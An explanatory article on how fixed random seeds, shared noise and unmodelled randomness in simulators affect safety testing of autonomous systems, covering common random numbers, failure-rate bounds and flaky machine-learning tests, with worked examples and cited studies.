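# How fixed random seeds and unmodelled noise in simulators can hide failures from safety testing

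## How simulators generate randomness, and what a seed fixes

In simulation-based safety testing, engineers run a controller, policy or agent, called the system under test, inside a computer model of the world and check whether it ever breaks a safety rule. They use this method for driverless cars, aircraft and robots because testing an unfinished design on a real road or in real airspace could kill someone, and because mathematical proofs of safety often do not scale to software this large. Before each run, the tester chooses a scenario, which sets the starting positions, speeds, weather and task. The simulator then moves the world forward in small steps while the system reacts to its sensor readings, and afterwards the tester checks the record of the run against the rule. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020)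 gives an example from aviation, in which two aircraft must never be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment.

Simulators include noise because real operation involves influences that nobody can predict exactly. Stanford AI Lab gives sensor errors, the behaviour of other agents and the weather as examples. Such an influence is a disturbance if the tester can set or sample it and has specified how probable its values are. Those probabilities typically come from real-world data or expert knowledge (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*).

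### From a seed to a sequence

Simulators usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator rather than from physical chance. The generator is an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers that look random. Jónasson (2026), in *Randompack*, traces the idea to the first computers and to the linear congruential generator of 1949, which uses only a multiplication, an addition and a remainder. For example, a toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. A seed of 7 gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The same rule then turns 6 into 1, and 1 into 8.

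| Seed | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 13 |

The numbers from 0 to 15 form a single cycle under this rule, and the seed only sets where in the cycle the draws begin. Seeds 7 and 6 start one place apart, so they produce the same sequence shifted by one draw.

The generator state is the generator's current position in its sequence, and it determines every later draw. A tester chooses the seed once, but the state changes with each draw. In the toy generator, the state is the last number drawn. Practical generators have far larger states. The Mersenne Twister, the default in Matlab, R and Python's random module, keeps a state of 312 64-bit words, while the seed may be a single small number such as 42. Jónasson warns that some generators behave poorly if a small seed goes directly into the state, and recommends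 a separate mixing step that spreads the seed over the whole state. After good mixing, seeds 42 and 43 start at unrelated positions.

Careless handling of states can make noise repeat without anyone noticing. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, demonstrate this by starting each run one state further along than the last. Their first run drew 0.134, 0.136, 0.451 and 0.021 (rounded), and the second drew 0.136, 0.451, 0.021 and 0.351, so three of its four values repeated those from the first run. They advise setting the seed once, at the beginning, and storing the state at the start of each run, so that anyone can repeat a single run later. *ImpCresst* (2026) describes a particle detector simulator that stores the state with every simulated event for this purpose.

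Two testers may therefore both report a "fixed seed" and mean different things. If a tester sets the seed once before a thousand runs, the state moves on from run to run, so each run gets new noise and the campaign as a whole is still repeatable. If the tester resets the seed before every run, all thousand start from the same state and draw on the same sequence of random numbers. This can also happen without the tester's knowledge, because some packages reset the seed internally. Morris and colleagues suggest checking for this by running the command twice and printing the state before the first run and after each run. If the state changes after the first run but not after the second, the package is resetting the seed.

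A simulator may also use random streams, each a sequence of draws reserved for one part of the simulator, such as the wind or a camera. Without streams, all parts draw from one sequence, so a single extra draw for the camera changes the random numbers used for all later wind. Two controllers given the same seed can then face different wind once they behave differently. Jónasson describes making streams either by jumping the generator far ahead, for instance by 2^64 steps, or by mixing an extra key, such as a task number, into the seed.

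The Eclipse Foundation's CIF simulator uses a cruder scheme. According to its manual page *Stochastic distributions and seeds*, each random distribution in a model takes the next seed in line. An initial seed of 5 gives the first three distributions seeds 5, 6 and 7, while an initial seed of 6 gives them 6, 7 and 8. Two runs whose initial seeds differ by one therefore share all but one of their underlying random sequences, but use the shared sequences for different distributions.

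### One step of a simulation

A single step of a simulator has the form

s' = f(s, a, w)

where s is the present state of the simulated world, a is the action of the system under test, w is the noise and s' is the next state. The transition model is this rule together with the probabilities of the noise it includes. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, a paper on searching for good control policies, use the same form and point out that it is fully general. They imagine a simulator with no generator of its own, which receives its random numbers from outside. Suppose the world should move to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3. The tester supplies a number w drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and f returns the first state if w is at most 1/3 and the second state otherwise.

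The function f is deterministic. From the starting state, the system picks an action, and f combines that state and action with the first noise value to produce exactly one next state. Each later step works the same way. So once the starting state, the system and all the noise are fixed, only one trajectory is possible, and every repetition reproduces it. This holds only if w includes every random influence on the run, including any random choices by the system.

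Suppose a safety test simulates a drone in gusts of wind. Let s be the drone's height error in metres. At each step the controller cancels the whole error (a = −s) and a gust w then moves the drone, so s' = s + a + w = w. Each gust is a draw from the toy generator, divided by 16, minus one half. With seed 7, the first four gusts are −0.125, −0.4375, 0 and 0.1875 metres. The drone hits an obstacle if it sinks half a metre below its intended height, which happens only when the generator draws 0. Seed 7 first produces a 0 on the eleventh draw, so a ten-step test with that seed passes however often the tester repeats it. With seed 9 the first draw is 0, and the drone hits the obstacle at the first step.

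### Where noise enters, and what a seed can miss

Noise can enter a simulated run at five places:

- The transition, as when wind pushes a vehicle sideways. The Vector Institute's *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* describes a test of this type, in which outside forces act on a cart that runs along a rail.
- The sensors. Robust Gymnasium's *Observation Disruptor* documents a separate module that takes the true state and passes an altered one to the agent. The physics of that step is unaffected, but the agent acts on a wrong reading.
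- The actuators. A brake or motor may carry out a command late or too weakly, so that the action in the equation differs from the one the system chose.
- The system's own sampling. Delecki and colleagues allow for a system that chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on what it observes.
- The computer's timing. Parallel calculations may finish in a different order, or a slow module may deliver its result a moment later than before.

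A seed controls only the generator that receives it. For example, Python's random module and the numerical library NumPy have separate default generators, so seeding one does not affect the other. A single seed may therefore not control sensor or actuator noise from an add-on module, or the random choices of a system that has its own generator or runs on another machine. The seed is most likely to control transition noise, because that noise usually comes from the simulator's main generator.

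Some variation between runs comes from timing rather than from a random number generator. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, review how this happens in game engines, the video-game software on which many driving simulators are built. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues stress that rounding alone is repeatable, but processor cores and graphics chips (GPUs) may do the same sums in a different order each time, which changes the result. Some game engines also use the duration of the last video frame as the length of the next physics step, so the simulated physics differs slightly between a busy computer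 and an idle one.

Rounding differences in the last decimal place are often harmless by themselves, but chaotic motion can amplify them until the outcome visibly changes, as *PhysLDM* (2026) notes for simulations of soft objects. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about robot simulators that run many copies of a world at once on a GPU. For robots whose parts work at different speeds, *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires much more than a seed. It guarantees an exact replay only if the log contains the inputs each part consumed, the times at which it ran and released its results, and its random outputs. Without such control, a simulator may be flaky, meaning that the same test can pass on one run and fail on another.

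Unmodelled noise is randomness that affects a run but is absent from the tester's transition model and list of disturbances. We can write w = (x, u), where x is the disturbances and u is the unmodelled noise. If the tester fixes only x, the run can still follow many trajectories, and the tester has no probabilities for them.

### Failure sets and coverage

*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) defines a set E that contains every sequence of disturbances that makes the system under test fail. Since the scenario matters as well, a fuller definition of the failure set is

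F = {(c, w₁, …, w_T) : scenario c with noise w₁, …, w_T breaks the safety rule}

where T is the number of steps. A failure in this sense belongs to a combination. In the drone example the starting height makes no difference, because the controller cancels it in one step, but that is unusual. A gust that is harmless at cruising height may be fatal beside a wall.

The possible runs of a simulator form a grid, with a row for each scenario and a column for each noise sequence. The failure set consists of the cells where the run fails, which may be scattered across the grid. The probability of failure is the total probability of those cells. A tester who varies the scenario but keeps the same noise sequence only tests cells in one column.

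State-space coverage measures something else: how much of the set of situations that could occur the test runs have visited. Corso and colleagues describe one way to calculate it. The tester lays n grid points over the state space at a spacing of δ, finds the distance d_j from each grid point to the nearest visited state, and computes

C = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(d_j, δ)/δ

The result is 1 if the runs passed through every grid point, and 0 if none of them came within δ of any.

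In practice, C may never come near 1, because many states are impossible to reach. Corso and colleagues count a state as reachable if some sequence of disturbances leads to it. When C stays low for this reason, they describe a rule of stopping the tests once further runs hardly raise coverage. But if every run repeats the same gusts, coverage may level off early even though other gusts would have led to new states. A state that only unmodelled noise can produce does not count as reachable under their definition.

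### Three conditions and three views

A test campaign can miss part of the failure set under three conditions. First, the tester may start every run from the same seed. Each scenario is then tested with only one random sequence, although the noise may still differ between scenarios that draw random numbers at different rates. Second, the same noise may repeat across scenarios because the tester replays a recording or restarts a dedicated noise stream for each run. Third, noise may enter from outside the transition model, for instance through a sensor module or thread scheduling, where the tester neither sets it nor knows its probability.

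Testers also disagree about how to treat the noise they do control. Some prefer to keep it fixed, so that engineers can replay a failing run or compare two systems under identical noise (a technique called common random numbers). Others would draw new noise in every run, as Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) do when they run a policy many times in a random simulator to put an upper limit on its probability of failure. Others would have an algorithm search for noise sequences that make the system fail, favouring the more likely ones, as in adaptive stress testing.

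## The case for fixed seeds: repeatable tests and fair comparisons

Engineers who keep the noise fixed want a test result to change only when the system under test changes. Chance and colleagues call determinism a key requirement for verifying driverless cars in simulation.

### Replaying failures and reading regression tests

Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian in one run out of fifty because a burst of sensor noise hides the pedestrian for half a second. An engineer who can replay that run can step through it, find the reading that delayed the brakes, change the code and test it against the same burst. Without a replay, the engineer has to wait for the crash to recur and will struggle to tell whether the change worked, since a run with new noise would pass 98% of the time even if the change did nothing. Passing the replay shows that this particular crash is gone, although a slightly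 longer burst might still cause one.

Engineers rerun regression tests after every change to the code to check whether it broke something that used to work. Suppose a team runs 200 of these tests each night, and each has a 1% chance of failing because of the noise alone. If the noise is new every night, at least one test fails on 87% of nights (1 − 0.99^200), even when nobody has touched the code. Each of those failures may point to a real weakness in the system, but it isn't evidence that yesterday's change broke anything. If the noise is fixed, a test that passed yesterday and fails today points directly to the change.

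A fixed seed makes a test repeatable only if nothing outside the seed's control varies. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, examined this problem in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. Developers often connect a learned policy to Gazebo through ROS 2, a system that passes messages between programs. Messages can arrive late, so the simulator may apply an action several physics steps after the observation that prompted it. GzDRL steps the simulation directly from the program that runs the policy, and each action takes effect at the next physics step. Over 100 repetitions of one task from the same initial state, the trajectories in GzDRL were effectively identical, while those produced through ROS 2 diverged.

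The same researchers then trained a drone to hover in ten runs. Five runs shared a learning seed, the other five each had a different one, and all ten used the same environment seed. The researchers scored every saved policy on the same 20 episodes.

| Learning seeds | Final score (mean ± standard deviation) | Saved policies identical across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed in all five runs | 18.43 ± 0.00 | 100% |
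| Five different seeds | 18.08 ± 1.27 | 0% |

A developer who changes both the training method and the seed could therefore see the score move by a point or more for reasons unrelated to the method. But the five identical runs gave no more information than one run would, and only the runs with different seeds showed how much the result depended on luck. Haridevan and colleagues also claim determinism only for state observations such as position and velocity, not for rendered sensors such as cameras, so a test of a drone that steers by camera might not replay exactly.

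### Common random numbers

Fixed noise also makes comparisons more precise. If a tester runs two controllers in different winds, one may do better only because its wind was milder. Giving both controllers the same noise sequences removes much of this luck. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, describe the technique as the simplest and probably the most widely used way to make simulated comparisons more efficient.

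Let A and B be the scores of the two systems in one run, for example their smallest distance from an obstacle, and let μ_A and μ_B be their averages over all possible noise. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = E[((A − μ_A) − (B − μ_B))²]

Multiplying out the square gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of (A − μ_A)(B − μ_B). It is positive if the two systems tend to do well in the same runs and badly in the same runs. The two variances depend on the systems, but the tester can influence the covariance. Separate noise makes it zero.

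If A and B each have a variance of 1, separate noise gives their difference a variance of 2. If shared noise gives them a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is also 0.8, and the variance of the difference falls to 1 + 1 − 2(0.8) = 0.4. The tester then needs a fifth as many runs for the same precision. For example, estimating the average difference with a standard error of 0.05 takes 160 runs of each system rather than 800.

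Safety tests often record only whether each run failed. Suppose system A fails in 5% of runs and system B in 4%, and every noise sequence that defeats B also defeats A. After 1,000 runs of each, the standard errors in percentage points are as follows.

| Quantity estimated | Separate noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the failure rates (1 point) | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Failure rate of A alone (5%) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

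The difference is barely larger than its standard error with separate noise, and about three times its standard error with shared noise. The second row does not improve, because sharing noise only changes which run of B the tester compares with each run of A. The thousand runs of A provide the same information about A either way, so running B on the same noise does not help a tester who wants an upper limit on A's failure rate.

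*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses shared random draws to compare language models, which compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and then draw one at random. If a tester unknowingly compares two identical copies of a model using separate draws, one copy can answer correctly where the other fails, and the tester may need many samples to establish that they are equally good. With shared draws, the copies give identical answers from the start. On three sets of test questions, covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming, shared draws needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions, without changing each model's own distribution of answers. The paper's proofs cover only answers of a single word or fragment, and some apply only to sufficiently similar models. Corvelo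 Benz and colleagues expect the gain when testers compare variants of one model.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that sharing the noise can change the result when an evaluation counts how often one model beats another instead of averaging each model's scores. If model A does very slightly better than model B under every noise sequence, A wins every comparison with shared noise but may win only a little over half with separate noise. They prove that win rates with shared and separate noise can differ however many samples the tester collects, and that this can change the ranking of three or more models. A tester who reports win rates should therefore state how the runs were paired.

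### How large the gain can be

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the correlation between the results of two versions of an economic simulator with 100 households and a government that learns its own tax policy. The government could also pay a universal basic income in one version but not the other. Both versions used the same 22 seeds, for a total of 44 runs, and each seed fixed the whole training run as well as the noise in the economy. Across three training objectives, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.99 for output and wealth inequality.

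Sharma converts a correlation ρ into an effective number of runs. If the two variances are about equal, r paired runs are worth about r/(1 − ρ) independent ones, so a correlation of 0.8 would make 44 runs worth 220. The table gives the estimated effects of the basic income when the government's objective combined output and equality. Inequality is measured on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount.

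| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth inequality | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income inequality | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per person (× 10⁵) | −0.942 | −3.142 to 1.257 | −23.051 to 21.165 |
| Taxes as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

The fall in wealth inequality is clearly distinguishable from zero with pairing, but could be noise without it. Sharma suggests that the correlations were so high because each seed led training towards one type of tax regime, which the basic income then adjusted only slightly. Two versions of one driving controller might behave similarly, but two controllers of different design might not. The study also covers only one simulator and one policy change.

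### When the correlation is weak or negative

Giving two runs the same seed does not guarantee that their results will be highly correlated. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual reason in models that simulate the spread of disease person by person. Most such models have no separate random streams, so a single extra draw in one run shifts the random numbers used for everything after it, and the two runs soon have little in common. A vaccine that can only help may then appear to increase disease, just as a better brake could appear to cause a crash.

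Their simulator, Starsim, keeps the numbers aligned in four steps:

1. Each type of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected, gets its own random stream. Its seed is the tester's seed plus a number computed from the decision's name.
2. At time step k, the program returns the stream to its start and jumps it ahead k times, so its position depends only on the seed and the time.
3. The program calls each stream at most once per time step and draws enough numbers for everyone who needs one.
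4. Each person has a slot that picks out one number from the batch, so an extra infection elsewhere does not shift anyone else's draw.

With this scheme, Klein and colleagues needed less than a tenth as many simulations for the same precision in some applications. A driving simulator built this way could produce the same gust 12 seconds into each run, whatever the car had done before.

Aligned noise can still affect two systems differently. Glasserman and Yao trace the benefit of aligning noise to monotonicity and continuity. Monotonicity means that the systems respond in the same direction, so noise that worsens one also worsens the other. Continuity means that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. They advise checking what happens when events change order. If one car reaches a junction just before a cyclist and another car just after, the same noise can have quite different consequences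 from then on.

If noise that helps one system hurts the other, the correlation is negative. Suppose one drone passes a mast on the left and another passes it on the right. A gust to the left pushes the first drone away from the mast and the second towards it. With a correlation of −0.5 and variances of 1, the variance of the difference rises from 2 to 3, so sharing the noise makes the comparison less precise. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments on a typical inventory model in which shared noise increased the variance in this way. In those experiments, giving each random input its own stream, shared across the policies, usually reduced the variance most, but not always.

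Shared noise can also make estimates of a single system worse. Testers sometimes run a simulator at a few settings and fit a statistical model that predicts the results at other settings. Chen, Ankenman and Nelson (2012), in *The effects of common random numbers on stochastic kriging metamodels*, found that using the same random numbers at every setting made these predictions less accurate but improved estimates of how fast the result changes between settings. For example, an unusually calm noise sequence makes every setting look safer than it is. This error largely cancels when the tester subtracts one setting's result from another's, but it remains in the prediction for each setting.

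### How many noise sequences a fixed set needs

The PEGASUS method, by Ng and Jordan, provides a mathematical argument for fixing the noise, and the argument depends on having many sequences. The aim is to find a good policy in some class of candidates. Ng and Jordan first draw m starting states and a noise sequence for each, and then evaluate every candidate on this same set:

V̂(π) = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ(π)

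Here Rᵢ(π) is the total reward that policy π earns from the i-th starting state with the i-th noise sequence, with later rewards counting for less. The starting states and noise sequences never change, so V̂ is always the same for a given policy. The search then becomes an ordinary optimisation problem, and any change in the score comes from a change in the policy.

The method's guarantee requires the estimate V̂(π) to be within ε of the true average V(π) for every policy in the class at once. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate and π* the policy that is truly best. Then

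V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε ≥ V̂(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε

so the chosen policy is at most 2ε worse than the best. Ng and Jordan prove that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if m is large enough. For a finite set of actions, the m they need grows no faster than a polynomial in the complexity of the policy class, the size of the rewards relative to ε, log(1/δ) and the effective length of the task. The number of possible states does not matter.

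The theorem does not give an exact number of sequences. For N policies scored only on pass or fail, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality does:

m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, a single policy needs 738 sequences, and 65,536 policies need 2,956. The requirement grows slowly because the same sequences can test every policy. With only one sequence, the error bound is wider than the entire 0-to-1 scale, so the formula guarantees nothing.

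A small set of fixed noise sequences can be enough to find a good policy. Ng and Jordan searched for a policy to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away despite random shifts in the rider's balance. They used 30 noise sequences, repeated the search ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 rides. The longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 km, close to the straight-line distance, whereas earlier work with the same simulator had reported rides of about 7 km.

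Ng and Jordan also show how a fixed set of noise sequences can mislead. They construct a problem with infinitely many actions, in which every action is equally likely to turn out well or badly but each responds to the noise differently. For any finite set of noise sequences, some action turns out well on all of them. A search would give that action a perfect score, although it is no better than the others. When there are infinitely many actions, their main theorem excludes such cases by assuming, among other things, that a small change in the state or the noise has only a limited effect on the next state. Developers who keep adjusting a system until it passes a fixed set of tests risk being misled in a similar way.

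### Choosing a varied set

The main objection to fixed noise is that tests can reveal only the failures caused by the noise sequences in the fixed set. The guarantee for PEGASUS does not resolve this problem, because it concerns average reward, which a rare crash hardly changes. If one noise sequence in a thousand causes a crash, a random set of 30 has a 97% chance of containing no such sequence. Defenders of fixed noise reply that the set can be much larger, and that with 3,000 sequences this chance falls to 5%. They add that testers can choose the sequences for variety instead of at random.

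Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to make that choice for agents that learn by trial and error. They define a test case as a starting state together with a key that determines all the randomness in the simulator's transitions. They also make each policy take its most likely action instead of drawing one at random, so every test gives the same result each time. Their method runs a group of policies on each candidate test case and selects for three properties:

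- Solvability: at least one policy in the group must pass.
- Difficulty: the score is the share of policies that fail.
- Diversity: the method sorts test cases into cells according to how much the policies' observations vary and how confident the policies are at the start. It keeps only the hardest case in each cell.

Betten and colleagues tested the method on simplified versions of four Atari games, using 15 policies to select the cases and 20 others to evaluate them. A policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. The 20 evaluation policies failed more often on the selected cases than on cases chosen because a single policy failed them. The difference was about 5 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game and on how the candidates were generated.

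They also compared the method with simply keeping the 2,500 hardest cases and counted how many different observations the evaluation policies encountered per test case.

| Game | Hardest 2,500 cases | Selected for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |

In Space Invaders, the hardest cases were evidently near-duplicates, and selecting for diversity helped a lot. Selecting for diversity brought no gain in Breakout, where transitions have no randomness and so don't depend on the key.

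These results support the claim that testers can make a fixed set more varied, at least in small games. They are weaker evidence about noise, because the experiments do not separate the effect of the keys from that of the starting states. A set with thousands of starting states could still contain little variety in its noise. The solvability rule removes cases that no policy could survive, but it also removes any case that defeats all 15 selection policies because of a shared weakness, which a safety tester would want to find. Taking only the most likely action also hides failures if the deployed system draws its actions at random and a rare draw causes the accident.

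## The case for new noise in every run: measuring failure rates

Testers who draw new noise in every run want to know how often a system will fail once people use it. Nobody chooses the gusts or sensor errors that a real vehicle meets, so these testers treat a safety claim as a claim about a probability. For a scenario c it is

p = P((c, w₁, …, w_T) ∈ F)

where F is the failure set and the noise follows its real-world probabilities. The tester runs the scenario n times, counts k failures and estimates p as k/n. This estimate is right on average only if the noise in each run comes from those same probabilities. If the runs are also independent, so that the noise in one gives no information about the noise in another, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and shrinks as n grows. But if every run repeats the same noise sequence, k/n is always 0 or 1, and more runs bring it no closer to p.

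### A failure in one run out of 500

Suppose a simulated car approaches a stopped lorry and brakes in time with 499 of 500 noise sequences, but crashes with the other. A single run misses the crash with probability 0.998, so n independent runs all miss it with probability 0.998ⁿ.

| Test campaign | Probability of missing the failure |
|---|---|
| One seed, replayed 1,000 times | 0.998 |
| 100 independent seeds | 0.819 |
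| 500 independent seeds | 0.368 |
| 1,000 independent seeds | 0.135 |
| 3,000 independent seeds | 0.0025 |

Replaying one seed 1,000 times gives no more information than running it once. If a crash occurs in 1 of every 500 runs on average, 500 runs with independent seeds will still miss it more than a third of the time. It takes 1,497 independent runs to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

If a team runs this scenario as a nightly regression test with a fixed seed, and the car's behaviour stays the same, the chance of ever seeing the crash is 0.2%. With a new seed each night, the chance reaches 52% after a year. If a fleet of these cars came up behind stopped lorries 10,000 times a day, it would crash about 20 times a day.

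The first time it is run, a fixed set of 3,000 randomly drawn noise sequences estimates the failure rate as well as 3,000 runs with new noise. But running the set again adds no information about noise outside it, and once developers have adjusted the car to pass, the set no longer gives a fair estimate.

### What a clean campaign proves

Suppose all n independent runs pass. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and the tester wants to know how high it could plausibly be. If the rate were p, all n runs would pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

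p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were higher than p_U, fewer than 5% of campaigns would finish without a failure. When n is large, 0.05^(1/n) is approximately 1 + ln(0.05)/n. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, p_U is roughly 3/n.

| Independent clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.003 |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.001 |

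If a tester replays one sequence 1,000 times, the runs count as only one independent draw, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.95. With 1,000 independent runs, the bound is 0.003. In either case, the tester can truthfully report 1,000 runs without a failure. The first bound is high because a single clean draw rules out almost nothing, not because the system is likely to fail.

A campaign with some failures also gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a higher one. For 1,000 independent runs, the bound is about 0.0030 with no failures and about 0.0047 with one.

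The team must choose the number of runs in advance and count every campaign. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.004 and a team runs campaigns of 1,000 tests. Whenever a campaign has a crash, the team makes a change that has no effect and starts again with new seeds. Each campaign has only a 1.8% chance of finishing without a crash, but the chance that at least one of 50 campaigns does so is 60%. If the team reports only that campaign, it will claim an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.003, which is below the true rate.

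The bound also applies only to the mix of scenarios in the campaign. If a tester spreads 1,000 runs evenly over 50 scenarios, each gets 20 runs, and the bound for any one of them is 0.14. If the scenarios share their noise, their results may be correlated, so the tester can't assume the runs are independent.

### Fixed seeds in machine-learning tests

Developers of machine-learning software face the same choice in their tests. Dutta, Shi and colleagues explain that tests in projects that depend on frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch are often flaky because the programs draw random numbers during training and inference. Many developers respond by setting a seed.

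In *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022) report what they describe as the first large-scale study of this practice. They repeatedly ran the tests of 114 machine-learning projects with and without the commands that set seeds, and found 461 tests that failed without them. For 42 of these, they tried to reduce the flakiness in other ways, such as tuning the algorithm's settings or changing the limits that its results had to meet. They sent these fixes to the developers, who had accepted 19 by the time of the paper.

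The 461 failures can't be counted as 461 bugs, because a test can also fail when its limit is too strict for a result that naturally varies. The accepted fixes show that developers were often willing to replace the seed with something better, but not how many bugs the seeds had hidden. Dutta and colleagues still call the fixed seed a workaround and warn that it can hide bugs that only a different sequence of computations would trigger.

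For example, suppose an image classifier's accuracy is normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and a test requires at least 0.90. The developer picks a seed that scores 0.92, and a later bug lowers every result by 0.015. The classifier still passes with that seed, scoring 0.905.

| Test | Fails without the bug | Fails with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed, limit 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
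| One new seed, limit 0.90 | 16% | 69% |
| One new seed, limit 0.88 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Average of ten new seeds, limit 0.9025 | 0.9% | 99% |

A looser limit prevents most false alarms but also lets most runs with the bug pass. Averaging over ten independent seeds solves both problems but takes ten times as many runs. *FASER*, a later paper by Xia, Dutta and colleagues, examines this trade-off between catching bugs and avoiding flakiness. It notes that developers typically rely on intuition when writing such tests, partly because they have no reliable way to compute reference results.

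Practices still differ. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of how attackers could exploit randomness in machine learning, found no consensus among popular frameworks on how to set seeds, and some seeds came from a fixed string. The study is about security rather than missed bugs, but it shows that developers can't assume their tools treat seeds the same way.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), an opinion piece on language model research, argues that it is risky to fix a single seed for replicability but acceptable to vary the seed to measure how sensitive a training method is to it.

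Failures found with new seeds can still be replayed if the test reports the seed it used. In a ticket about event simulation tests for Kafka, a system that passes data between programs, developers at Apache suggested printing the seed whenever a test fails. They proposed then switching to unpredictable seeds, so that every repeated build would test something new. They also wanted an easier way to run a test with one particular seed, because each test case ran several seeds and failures were tedious to reproduce.

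### How a few seeds can make noise look unimportant

Comparing the results of a few seeds is a poor way to find out whether noise matters if each run either passes or crashes. If 5% of noise sequences cause a crash, three seeds all pass 86% of the time, and nine seeds all pass 63% of the time. When all the seeds pass, the measured variation between them is zero, even though noise decides whether the system crashes. Even if half of all noise sequences cause a crash, three seeds all give the same result 25% of the time, though nine seeds do so only 0.4% of the time.

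Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, a study of language-model agents that store their answers and read them back later. Each run began with ten records about an invented fact, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight records, answered a question and added its answer to the store. In one version, the first 45 additions were guaranteed to be true. The researchers ran five models on the same seeds and split the variance in the final share of false records into three parts.

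| Source of variance | Three seeds | Nine seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between seeds | 2.0% | 68.8% |
| Differences between models | 94.4% | 14.2% |
| Remainder | 3.6% | 17.0% |

With three seeds, the choice of model seemed to explain almost all the variation in the results. With nine seeds, the results fell into two groups. The store ended up 64% to 71% false on four seeds and 14% to 20% false on the other five. The original three-seed runs averaged about 16% false, which is possible only if all three seeds belonged to the cleaner group, so those runs could not have shown the difference between the groups.

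Running five models on each seed did little to help. If m models share each of s seeds and their results have a correlation of ρ within a seed, the effective number of runs is

sm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Five models were each run on the same nine seeds. Because results from runs sharing a seed had a correlation of 0.69, the 45 runs gave only about as much information as 12 independent ones. In later runs with 44 seeds, the correlation was still between about 0.5 and 0.7. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers compared two treatments on the same seed, because the seed's effect largely cancelled, as with common random numbers.

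Testing only a few seeds also gave misleading failure rates. In the version without guaranteed true additions, a run counted as captured if more than half of its final store was false. The model gemma-3-27b was captured on none of its first three seeds, but on 30 of 44 later ones. Across all five models, the capture rate rose from 47% with three seeds to 79% with 44.

Results that never vary can still be informative if the tester uses enough seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was captured on all 20 seeds, and Chen and colleagues calculate a 95% lower bound of 0.861 on its probability of capture. The bound is 0.05^(1/20), the same calculation as for a clean campaign, with failures in place of passes.

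The seed in this study determined the topic and the false value, and the researchers stress that it "is not a noise knob". So the 69% figure measures differences between what this report calls scenarios, not how much wind or sensor noise matters in a vehicle test. But the same sampling problem applies to noise, because a tester who has tried three noise sequences can't tell whether a fourth would behave differently.

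### When failures are too rare to count

Independent runs become impractical when failures are very rare. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 3/q clean runs to show that the failure rate is below q. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs. At ten seconds each, these would take almost a year on one processor. For one in a billion, the three billion runs would take about 950 years.

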